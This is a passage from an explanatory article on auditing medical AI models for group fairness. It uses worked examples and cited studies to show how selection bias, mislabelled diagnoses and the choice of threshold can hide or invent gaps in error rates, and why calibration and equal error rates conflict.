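The strong condition often won't hold, because a sensible lender approves better-than-average applicants from both groups. A weaker condition covers this case. If selection inflates the TPR more for group b than for group a across a range of thresholds, every adjusted classifier with both thresholds in that range disadvantages group b. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, this was true of every adjusted classifier whose TPR in the dataset was between 0.58 and 0.95. A medical equivalent would be doctors who refer the more obviously ill patients in both groups but expect clearer symptoms from group b.

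Kallus and Zhou also used records from New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians they considered suspicious. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon and treated it as a tool for deciding whom to stop. They adjusted it to target 11% of the innocent people in every group in the stop records, then estimated what that rate would be in the city's population.

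| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, stop records | Innocent people wrongly targeted, city population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Equalising both error rates instead gave 14% for every group in the stop records and between 15% and 22% in the city.

The city figures are estimates, since nobody searched a random sample of New Yorkers. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match the city's mix of precincts and races. They assumed that, within each precinct and race, residents resemble the people police stopped in all other variables, including 30 recorded reasons for suspicion. This assumption is doubtful, because officers presumably stopped people who looked more suspicious than their neighbours. The study is therefore better evidence that where police make stops can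 reopen a closed gap than of the city's actual error rates.

### Reweighting towards the target population

The same reweighting can correct an audit. Each person in the dataset gets a weight that reflects how under-represented similar people are:

w(x, a) = P(T = 1 | x, a) / P(Z = 1 | x, a).

The corrected TPR of a group is the total weight of its flagged sick patients divided by the total weight of all its sick patients. In the X-ray example, group B's obvious cases have a weight of 1 and its subtle cases a weight of 540/240 = 2.25. The model flags 342 of the 360 obvious cases and 144 of the 240 subtle ones, so the corrected TPR is

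(342 + 2.25 × 144) / (360 + 2.25 × 240) = 666 / 900 = 0.74.

Developers can also choose their thresholds using the corrected rates, which removes the gap in the target population and not just in the dataset.

Calculating the weights requires data on the target population, though not its outcomes. A lender may have the application forms of people it rejected and can use them to estimate each applicant's chance of approval. Police have no records of people they never stopped, so Kallus and Zhou used census data. The problem is harder for an X-ray model, because its features are the image itself and people who were not X-rayed have no image. A hospital could base the weights on symptoms and age instead, but only if these capture how subtle the disease is. Otherwise it would have to X-ray a random sample of the people it normally does not X-ray. If the dataset contained no subtle cases from group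 B, weighting could not make up for their absence.

The method also assumes that data are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same observed features and group, entry into the dataset is unrelated to the true outcome. Kallus and Zhou note that this assumption fails if loan applicants take offers elsewhere and whether they get those offers depends on their creditworthiness. In a hospital, it fails if doctors refer patients because of symptoms that nobody records.

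Suppose that group B also includes 5,400 healthy people whose X-rays would look just like the subtle cases. Because they have no cough, the hospital X-rays only 600 of them. Even if the developers knew how common such images are in the population, they would calculate a weight of 5,940/840, or about 7.1, instead of the correct 2.25. The corrected TPR would be 0.66, which is 8 points too low, while the uncorrected TPR was 7 points too high.

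When developers can't verify how patients entered the data, they can calculate how strong the selection would have to be to matter. If subtle cases in group B get an X-ray r times as often as obvious ones, the group's TPR in the target population is

(0.57 + 0.24/r) / (0.60 + 0.40/r).

The gap stays below 5 points as long as r is above about 0.56, and clinicians may be able to judge whether such a value is realistic. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops a general form of this sensitivity analysis for selection bias and two other kinds of bias. Demographic parity, meaning equal flag rates, was the most robust of the measures it compares. Measures of predictive parity, which compare how often a model's predictions turn out to be right in each group, were the most fragile.

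### The same models on biased and unbiased test sets

Real datasets rarely come with an unbiased version for comparison, so Wick and colleagues simulated one. Each person in their data has a true label and a recorded one, and errors in the recorded label depend on the person's group. They trained several classifiers and measured fairness as the ratio of the two groups' selection rates (the share of each group that a classifier labels positive). Fairer classifiers tended to look less accurate when scored against the recorded labels, but more accurate when scored against the true ones.

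This result comes from a simulation that assumes the true label is independent of the group. When Wick and colleagues used data on reoffending that violated this assumption, enforcing fairness reduced accuracy unless the label bias was large. The assumption also fails for many diseases, because their frequency varies with age or sex.

Another experiment made positive cases from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data, but not in the test data. An ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. Two debiased classifiers, one trained with a fairness penalty and one on reweighted data, overcompensated and became unfair to the other group.

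*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains the overcompensation with a model in which a person's chance of entering the dataset depends only on their label and group. Suppose each group has 100 sick and 100 healthy people, and a classifier makes no mistakes. All of group A enters the dataset, but half of group B's sick people are missing. In the dataset, the classifier flags 50% of group A and 33% of group B (50 of 150). To raise group B's rate to 50%, developers must also flag 25 of its healthy people. A random test split would then show equal rates, but in the full population the adjusted classifier flags 62.5% of group B and 50% of group A.

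Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if selection makes positive cases a smaller share of one group but not of the other, a model that is fair in the full population will show a gap in flag rates on the selected data, unless the features carry no information about the label. Label errors don't create this gap, because they leave the people in the dataset and their features unchanged. That is why the same debiasing methods worked when the labels were the only problem.

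Whether an audit detects the bias also depends on the measure it uses. An audit of equalized odds would have detected the overcompensation, because the adjusted classifier has a false positive rate of 25% in group B and 0% in group A, both in the dataset and outside it. In the X-ray example, where selection depended on how the disease looked, the same kind of audit missed the gap.

In simulations, Favier and colleagues trained models on biased data and tested them on fair data. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method reduced disparity well under label bias, but under selection bias it disadvantaged one group. Reweighting by group and label can in theory reverse this kind of selection, but it also did worse than expected, and the researchers had no firm explanation.

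Wick and colleagues found a method that withstood selection bias. They calculated the fairness penalty on unlabelled data from people who had not gone through the selection, and the ratio of selection rates stayed close to 1 however strong the bias was. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper, *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), considered the need for such data a critical limitation because it isn't obvious how to collect them. Kallus and Zhou's reweighting has the same limitation.

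In *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison with real chest X-rays. They combined images from Boston and Stanford so that the hospital an image came from was correlated with whether the patient had atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. In the most extreme version, 95% of the patients with the disease came from one hospital and 95% of those without it from the other. A model could therefore learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

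They tested each model on four sets. A random split produces the "confounded" set, which has the same link between hospital and disease as the training data. The table gives each model's AUC on the other three sets. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Rebalancing | Causal bootstrapping |
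|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded (hospital unrelated to disease) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Reversed (opposite link) | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Unseen (images from a third source) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

A model that recognised only the hospital would classify 95% of the confounded set correctly and 5% of the reversed set. The ordinary model did well on the confounded set, so a developer with only a random split would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Gowda and colleagues warn that the standard practice of testing on such data alone can be misleading.

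Both debiasing methods change how often training draws each patient, so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease. If half of all patients are sick, causal bootstrapping draws a sick patient from the hospital with few sick patients 19 times as often as a sick patient from the other hospital. Rebalancing needs a record of each patient's hospital, but causal bootstrapping can work without one if the data include a mediator, a variable such as a biomarker through which the disease affects the image. The researchers had to simulate the mediator.

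The same design works for fairness audits if auditors use patient groups in place of hospitals. They can build unconfounded and reversed test sets by resampling an ordinary test set, as long as it contains every combination of group and diagnosis. But resampling can't add people who were never in the dataset, and it doesn't reproduce everything that changes when a model moves to another hospital.

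### What an audit of the dataset can detect

Some tools look for bias in the dataset before anyone trains a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present one called G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University with the US Food and Drug Administration. For each recorded attribute, such as age, clinic or camera settings, it calculates two quantities:

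- Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between them, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the diagnosis once the attribute is known.
- Detectability measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the image, text or table that the classifier will receive. If the disease affects the image, G-AUDIT trains this model separately within each diagnosis, so that signs of the disease don't give the attribute away.

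An attribute is a possible shortcut if a classifier could detect it in the input and use it to guess the label. The hospital in the X-ray experiment is an example.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a public dataset of 25,331 skin lesion images labelled malignant or benign. The most suspicious attributes were the year of collection and the height and width of the image, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of 0.86 to 0.89. The researchers suggest that image size indicates the camera type or the clinic. Skin colour had a detectability of 0.42 but a utility of 0.000, so it was no use as a shortcut to the label. A classifier may still work less well on some skin colours, because cancers may be harder to detect on them.

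To show how much a shortcut could affect performance, they added an artificial one, such as a watermark, to the images and adjusted its utility to match that of the real attributes. They then reversed its link with the diagnosis in the test data. In this worst case, the AUC fell by about 0.2. On a random split, the link would have stayed the same, so the drop would not have appeared.

Shortcuts that seem unrelated to patients can still affect groups differently. In medical notes that Drenkow and colleagues checked for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex for two of three tasks. But all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black. A classifier that relied on specialty could therefore produce gaps by sex and race without using either directly.

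G-AUDIT can only examine attributes that someone recorded, and in the skin collection it had to exclude images with missing values. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate predictor. Age may be linked to cancer because older people get it more often or because one clinic treated mostly older patients, and an expert has to decide which.

Other tools also work with the people already in the data. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses algorithms to search for subgroups with poor results, and finds significantly larger gaps than comparing recorded demographic groups does. Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* describes AEquity, which detects and reduces biases in training datasets. Its developers tried it on chest X-rays.

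In the X-ray example, an auditor could use tools of this kind to examine the 600 sick patients from group B in as much detail as the records allow, but could not use them to show that another 300 are missing. Evidence of that has to come from outside the dataset, for example from comparing how often each group gets an X-ray, or how advanced the disease is at diagnosis.

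## How biased diagnoses in the test labels hide or invent a gap

Even a test set that includes every sick person can contain wrong diagnoses. Label bias means that errors in the recorded diagnoses are more frequent, or of a different kind, for some groups than for others. A random split puts these errors into both the training and the test labels, so a model can learn to repeat them and the audit will count them as correct.

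### An unfair model that passes and a fair one that fails

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 sick and 900 healthy patients in the test set. The records are right about everyone in group A. In group B, doctors missed the disease in 30 of the sick patients, so the records list them as healthy, and auditors see 70 sick and 930 healthy patients.

The developers' two candidate models both flag 90% of the recorded cases and 10% of the truly healthy patients in each group. They differ only on the 30 overlooked patients. The record-matching model flags none of them, as a model might if its training labels contained the same omissions, while the fair model flags 27.

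| | Group A, either model | Group B, record-matching model | Group B, fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases flagged | 90 of 100 | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Overlooked cases flagged | none exist | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| TPR in the audit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True TPR | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| FPR in the audit | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.126 |
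| True FPR | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The audit reports a TPR of 0.90 for both models in group B. That is correct for the fair model, but the record-matching model finds only 63 of the group's 100 sick patients. The measured FPRs do differ, but they make the record-matching model look fairer. The audit counts the fair model's 27 extra detections as false alarms, which puts that model's FPR 2.6 points higher in group B than in group A. For the record-matching model, the difference is 0.3 points.

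Developers who relied on this audit would choose the record-matching model. If they instead tried to debias the fair model by raising group B's threshold until the group's measured FPR fell to 0.10, they would probably stop flagging some of its sick patients. Other measures are misleading too. Half of the fair model's flags are correct in each group, but judged by the recorded diagnoses, 50% are correct in group A and only 35% in group B.

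### Bounds on the true rate

Let u be the share of a group's sick patients whom the records list as healthy, t the TPR in the audit, and m the share of the overlooked patients whom the model flags. If the records never list a healthy person as sick, then

true TPR = (1 − u)t + um.

The audit measures t but not m, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The true TPR therefore lies between

(1 − u)t and (1 − u)t + u.

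For group B, with u = 0.30 and t = 0.90, this gives a true TPR between 0.63 and 0.93. Group A's true TPR is 0.90, so group B's could be anywhere from 27 percentage points worse to 3 points better. The width of the range is u, so adding more patients doesn't narrow it.

The measured TPR is correct if m = t, meaning the model detects overlooked patients as often as recorded ones. That is plausible if the omissions were accidents, such as a form nobody filled in. It is much less plausible if doctors overlooked these patients because their disease was hard to see, since the model will probably have trouble detecting it too.

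Missed diagnoses don't cancel out just because they are equally common in both groups. If doctors also overlooked 30% of group A's sick patients, its true TPR would lie between 0.63 and 0.93 too, so the gap could be as large as 30 points in either direction.

Sometimes the number of false positives narrows the range. When the model flags an overlooked patient, the audit counts a false positive. If a model flagged only 9 of the 930 patients recorded as healthy in group B, it would have found at most 9 of the 30 overlooked ones, and its true TPR could not exceed 0.72. Auditors who knew u could then prove a gap of at least 18 points, even though the measured TPRs were equal.

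The formula leaves out healthy people recorded as sick. These errors can have a large effect because healthy patients usually outnumber sick ones. Suppose clerical mistakes reverse 5% of all diagnoses at random in two groups of 1,000 people, one with 100 sick people and the other with 200. The model has a true TPR of 0.90 and a true FPR of 0.10 in both. In the group with 100 sick people, 95 of them are recorded as sick, along with 45 healthy people. The model flags about 90 of these 140, so its measured TPR is 0.64. In the other group, the same calculation gives 175 of 230, or 0.76. The model's true rates and the rate of clerical errors are the same in both groups, so the audit finds a gap of 12 points only because the disease is more common in one of them.

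The effect of label errors also depends on group size. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) kept trained models fixed and randomly reversed up to 30% of the test labels. In every dataset, the measured calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. In an income-prediction task, reversing 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. The data were census and credit records and online comments, and the label errors were artificial, so the effects could be much larger or smaller in hospitals.

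### Where wrong diagnoses come from

Doctors can't record a disease that nobody looked for. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, cite evidence that Black patients in emergency departments are less likely than white patients to receive diagnostic imaging, after adjustment for other characteristics. Patients who are never imaged are absent from the data, but a patient who has an X-ray and never gets the follow-up scan that would have revealed a tumour is listed as healthy.

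Other labels are wrong because they record something other than the disease. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes the best-known case. American health systems used the algorithm to select patients for extra help with complex health needs, and its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future health care costs. Black and white patients with the same risk score had about the same costs, so an audit of calibration against the algorithm's own label would have found little wrong. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, because unequal access to care means that less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

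Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues applied the same design to a chest X-ray model that predicts the "No Finding" label. They linked X-rays in the MIMIC-CXR collection to hospital records and checked the model's scores against three other outcomes: whether the patient survived the hospital stay, whether the stay lasted less than 10 days, and whether it ended within 7 days of the X-ray. Calibration did not differ significantly between groups when measured against the original labels, but some differences appeared when it was measured against the hospital outcomes. At the same predicted chance of "No Finding", patients in the ethnic category "Other" died more often and stayed longer, and the frequency of long stays also varied with age.

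This is evidence of label bias only if equally healthy patients in every group have the same chance of a short stay. That is doubtful for age, since hospitals may keep older patients longer for good reasons. The researchers call the test a proof of concept.

Most large X-ray datasets, like MIMIC-CXR, also contain errors made by the software that turns radiologists' reports into labels. *CheXclusion* (2020), an early study of fairness gaps in chest X-ray models, calls these labels at best "silver" and warns that their errors could compound a model's own. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) describe a MIMIC-CXR patient with a history of lymphoma and a new fever. The radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software labelled the image as pneumonia, apparently because it misread the report's negative mentions.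 Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert disagreed with a substantial number of them.

Such errors become label bias if the software handles some groups' reports worse than others'. Jones and Glocker give the example of a hospital with reports in several languages, where the software handles one language better than another.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested whether label accuracy differed between groups of patients. A radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. The label was correct for only 64.1% of the reports. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

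Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. With 200 reports per combination, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two combinations is about 9 points. The check also included no reports that the software had labelled as diseased, so it could not detect false positives. And because the radiologist read the reports without seeing the images, the check could not catch disease that the original radiologist had missed. The study therefore tests the software but does not show whether doctors miss more disease in some groups.

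### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Nobody knows the true diagnoses in most medical datasets, so researchers usually study label bias by adding errors to labels they assume to be right. They train a model on the altered labels and test it on the original ones.

Jones and Glocker relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, for eleven combinations of a dataset and a patient attribute, such as age in skin images. They also measured how well a network could recognise the group from the image alone. Where the network recognised the group poorly (an AUC below 0.9), the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, because the model had to use one rule for everybody and the other group's correct labels kept that rule mostly right. Where groups were easier to recognise, the model could learn a separate rule for the mislabelled group, and that group's accuracy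 fell further. Groups were easy to recognise in all the chest X-ray combinations, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99 for age, race and sex, so a chest X-ray model could easily learn to miss disease in a group whose diagnoses are missing from the labels.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They changed different shares of women's positive labels to negative in the training and validation data, then measured the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women.

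| Women's positive labels changed | TPR gap on unchanged test labels |
|---|---|
| None | 1 point |
| 20% | 9 points |
| 80% | 40 points |
| All | 48 points |

For comparison, removing every woman from the training data without changing any labels produced a gap of only 6 points. Adding data from a disadvantaged group may therefore help little if that group's labels are biased. But the unchanged labels may be wrong, because software extracted them from reports too.

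The mammography experiment mentioned earlier, in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, shows how label errors can also affect performance through the choice of threshold. Radiologists grade breast tissue from A (mostly fatty) to D (very dense), and the model had to separate C and D from A and B. The researchers grouped the roughly 192,000 images by scanner maker: Hologic (89%), GE (8%) and Fujifilm (3%). In one group at a time, they relabelled all images from 30% of the category C patients as not dense. They set the threshold to give an overall FPR of 10% on the validation set, once with correct labels and once with labels containing the same errors. They then measured performance against correct test labels.

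| Group with wrong labels | Its TPR with no wrong labels | Its TPR, threshold set on correct labels | Its TPR, threshold set on biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| GE | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Fujifilm | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |

For Hologic, training on wrong labels did little harm by itself. The model gave dense images lower scores, but a lower threshold could compensate. But with biased validation labels, every mislabelled image the model flagged counted as a false positive. Bringing the apparent FPR down to 10% required a much higher threshold, at which the true FPR for Hologic was only 1.2% and the model missed almost half of Hologic's dense images.

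Correct validation labels helped the two small groups much less. Hologic's images dominate the overall FPR and so determine the threshold, which was too high for the lowered scores of GE or Fujifilm images. Developers would need correct training labels for those groups or a separate threshold for each.

An audit on biased test labels could have missed this. After 30% of category C is relabelled, about 28% of Fujifilm's dense images are no longer recorded as dense. Applied in reverse, the bounds above imply that Fujifilm's true TPR of 0.728 could appear in such an audit as any value from 0.62 to 1.00. Hologic's labels were right, so its TPR would appear as its true value, 0.910. The audit could therefore have shown a lower TPR for Fujifilm than for Hologic, an equal one or a higher one.

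The researchers also assigned images at random to three artificial groups and mislabelled one of them. With a threshold set on biased labels, the true positive rate fell from about 0.915 to 0.827 in all three. Even an audit with perfect test labels would have found no gap between these groups, though the model had become worse for all of them. The study used scanner makers as stand-ins for patient groups and tested only one error rate in one direction, so it demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how large the problem is in practice.

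Real errors may be less convenient than simulated ones. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 school records with two sets of real labels. The biased labels are people's guesses about how each pupil would do, and the less biased ones are the pupils' actual results. The researchers trained models on the guesses using a range of debiasing methods, then scored each model against both sets of labels.

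Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the less biased ones, so a benchmark with only biased labels would have led users to choose the wrong methods. This agrees with the simulation by Wick and colleagues, which used artificial labels. But 856 records leave few for testing, the actual results may still reflect some bias, and a guess about a pupil's grades differs from a missed diagnosis. Defrance and colleagues call for more datasets with two sets of labels.

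### The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

Much of the concern about chest X-ray models goes back to Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. They split each dataset randomly by patient and used the same threshold for everyone. They measured underdiagnosis as the false positive rate for the label "No Finding", which is the share of patients recorded as ill whom the model classified as healthy.

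In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had an even higher rate. For example, the rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. CheXpert and the combined data gave similar results for sex and age, but in the NIH data the rate was highest for men and patients over 80. The researchers point out that the NIH test set included only 37 "No Finding" images from patients over 80, and that the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

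They also looked at overdiagnosis, where the models call healthy patients ill. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. Random noise would have raised both rates, so they concluded that the models were selectively calling underserved patients healthy.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that this design can't show underdiagnosis by the model. If doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, the random split would have put the same errors into the test labels. An unfair model might then show no gap, and a fair one might show a gap because it correctly recognised patients the doctors had missed. Attributing the measured gaps to the model's own errors requires assuming that the test labels are right. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would also be right, and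 the model could not have learned underdiagnosis from them.

Bernhardt and colleagues also suggested that the gaps could arise because "No Finding" is more common in some groups than in others. In CheXpert, the label applies to 7% to 9% of the images of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of those of women under 40. A model gives higher "No Finding" scores to groups in which the label is more common. With one threshold for everyone, it will then misclassify more of those groups' sick patients as healthy and fewer of their healthy patients as sick. Developers could correct this with reweighting or separate thresholds, but they would need new labels to correct systematic mislabelling. The critics argued only that the experiment couldn't distinguish a biased model from a biased dataset, not that the models were fair. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made the same point in a second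 comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to the criticism. Their original paper had already acknowledged that the labels come from clinical records and "may already contain the same bias", and that the labelling software could be a large source of bias. It described the result as bias amplification, in which a model adds to an existing error in medical care. It also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease is more common in one group, because a missed patient goes untreated whatever the cause. It objected to separate thresholds because small groups provide too little data to set them and the number of thresholds multiplies when groups are combined.

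A fair model tested on records with missed diagnoses would show more overdiagnosis in the underserved group, as in the worked example, where the fair model's extra detections counted as false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues generally found less overdiagnosis in underserved groups, so missed diagnoses in the test labels can't produce the published pattern by themselves if the model is fair. A single threshold for all groups can produce it, and so can a model that has learned to label patients in some groups healthy too often.

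Later results from Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 study, fit the threshold explanation. In MIMIC-CXR, their ordinary model underdiagnosed Black patients more than white patients at a fixed threshold, but its AUC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups. The model ranked patients about equally well in both groups, and the gap arose from where the threshold fell on the scores. However, they calculated AUC and calibration error from the same disputed labels, so a model that had learned to repeat the doctors' omissions could also produce this result.

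The 2021 study is therefore good evidence that such models, used with one threshold, miss recorded disease more often in some groups. It is much weaker evidence about why this happens, or about how often the models miss unrecorded disease. Researchers still use the same measure, the "No Finding" FPR. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20% in this rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in MIMIC.

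### Relabelling

Bernhardt and colleagues consider new, unbiased labels the most effective remedy for systematic mislabelling, and perhaps the only one. Relabelling the test set, or a random part of it, is enough for an audit. Rafferty and Rajan think relabelling whole datasets by hand is impractical, but they recommend having experts check representative samples.

Experts have to check patients who are healthy according to both the model and the records, as well as the apparent false positives, where the model's prediction differs from the record. In the worked example, reviewing only the fair model's false positives in group B would uncover 27 overlooked patients and put its TPR at 90 of 97, or 0.93, which is slightly too high. Reviewing only the record-matching model's false positives would uncover no overlooked patients, so its TPR would stay at 0.90, when the true value is 0.63.

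Those checks require many patients, because overlooked cases are rare among the apparently healthy. Group B has 30 among 930. If experts relabelled a random 300 of the 930, they would find about 10. The 95% interval for the whole group would then be roughly 11 to 49 overlooked patients, meaning that the records missed between 14% and 41% of the sick. Auditors can use the experts' time better by checking a larger share of the flagged patients than of the others and weighting the results accordingly.

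Relabelling assumes that the experts can see what the original doctors missed and that they make no more mistakes with one group than with another. Experts who reread only the reports can correct the software's errors but not the radiologist's. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues expect newer language models to extract labels more accurately, but note that biases in how radiologists read images and write reports would remain. Experts who reread the images can find overlooked disease only if it is visible there.

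Adebayo and colleagues estimate how much each training label contributes to a measured disparity, so that reviewers can check the most influential labels first. In their tests, this method was 10% to 40% better at identifying labels worth correcting than methods based only on the model's overall loss. But the disparity has to be measured on test data, and if the test labels are biased, reviewers may start with the wrong patients.

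Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no correct labels. It compares how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, on the assumption that wrong labels make a group harder to separate. The measure responded to errors they had added to NIH X-rays and to census data, but those errors were random, so a model couldn't predict them. In the worked example, the record-matching model gives the overlooked patients low scores that match their wrong labels, so group B would not look harder to separate. The measure can also give a false alarm if a disease really is harder to see in one group.

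### Confirmed outcomes

Auditors can avoid relying on the software or the radiologist's reading by using a later, more reliable result, such as a biopsy, a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis within the following year. The later result may reveal a tumour that doctors missed on the X-ray.

Labels based on follow-up work if follow-up is equally complete in every group. If overlooked patients from group B are less likely to return, or more likely to go to a different hospital, their disease stays unrecorded and the original bias reappears in the new label. Restricting the audit to patients who had the confirming test doesn't solve the problem, because doctors chose whom to test. Once the model is in use, its own flags also influence who is tested.

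Outcomes such as death or length of stay are available for almost every hospital patient, but they depend on treatment as well as disease. Auditors can use them as a second check, as in the study by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues. If a model looks fair when tested against diagnoses but unfair when tested against survival, auditors have a reason to relabel a sample from the affected group, though they don't yet know which result is right.

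### Sensitivity analysis

When nobody can check the labels, auditors can calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the verdict, using the same kind of sensitivity analysis as for missing patients. Suppose the measured TPR is 0.90 in both groups, the records are right about group A, and the tolerance is 5 points. The table shows the bounds for different shares of overlooked patients in group B.

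| Share of B's sick patients overlooked | Possible true TPR in B | Share of them the model must flag to stay within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.855 to 0.905 | any |
| 10% | 0.81 to 0.91 | at least 40% |
| 20% | 0.72 to 0.92 | at least 65% |
| 30% | 0.63 to 0.93 | at least 73% |

Sampling error aside, the audit's conclusion holds without further assumptions if doctors overlooked no more than about 5.6% of group B's sick patients. Above that, it depends on what share of the overlooked patients the model detects. If the omissions were accidental, it is reasonable to assume a share close to 90%, which keeps the model within the tolerance in every row. If doctors overlooked the subtlest cases, the model may detect fewer than 40%.

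For this analysis, auditors need a plausible range for the share of overlooked patients and some idea of why doctors overlooked them. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues note that the observed data can't provide either without further assumptions. Auditors can get the share from a relabelled sample, or from studies of how often doctors miss the disease in each group. If they also allow for errors in group A's records, or for healthy people recorded as sick, the range widens further.

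## What equal error rates do and do not show when the data are sound

Suppose the test patients represent the target population, their recorded diagnoses are correct, and the sample is large enough to make sampling error negligible. Even then, comparing error rates between groups doesn't prove that a model is biased or unbiased.

### Correct risks and unequal error rates

A hypothetical model sorts X-rays into suspicious and unremarkable. In both group A and group B, 60% of patients with a suspicious image and 20% of patients with an unremarkable one have the disease. The model gives patients with suspicious images a score of 0.6 and the rest a score of 0.2, so it is perfectly calibrated, and it flags everyone who scores above 0.5. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have suspicious images.

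| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a risk of 0.6 (flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| – sick | 300 | 120 |
| Patients with a risk of 0.2 (not flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| – sick | 100 | 160 |
| Prevalence | 40% | 28% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 300/400 = 0.75 | 120/280 = 0.43 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 200/600 = 0.33 | 80/720 = 0.11 |

The TPR gap is 32 percentage points, although the model estimates every patient's risk correctly and applies the same rule to everyone. It misses a larger share of group B's sick patients because more of them have unremarkable images.

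Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend decisions of this kind in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. If each type of error is equally harmful for every patient, the best decision is to flag anyone whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the relative harm of the two types. The threshold is 0.5 when a missed case is as bad as a false alarm. But error rates are averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on the group's mix of risks as well as on how the model treats each patient.

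The error rates also depend on the threshold. If a missed case were more than four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall below 0.2 and the software would flag everyone. Both gaps would then be zero, though the scores would be the same.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three fairness conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, sick people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should healthy people. If the last condition fails, healthy people in one group get higher scores on average than healthy people in the other, though they have done nothing to warrant them.

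All three can hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the model predicts perfectly. The reason is short. Let μ be a group's prevalence, s₁ the average score of its sick members and s₀ that of its healthy members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its prevalence:

μs₁ + (1 − μ)s₀ = μ, which rearranges to s₀ = μ(1 − s₁ + s₀).

If two groups have the same s₁ and s₀ but different μ, the equation can hold for both only if s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the model never errs. In the example, the average score of sick patients is 0.50 in group A and 0.37 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conditions can nearly hold only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

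*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* calculates how large the conflict is. For a yes-or-no outcome and a model that is calibrated in the population as a whole, the identity is

weighted sum of the three gaps = mean squared error × (A's share of the sick − A's share of the healthy).

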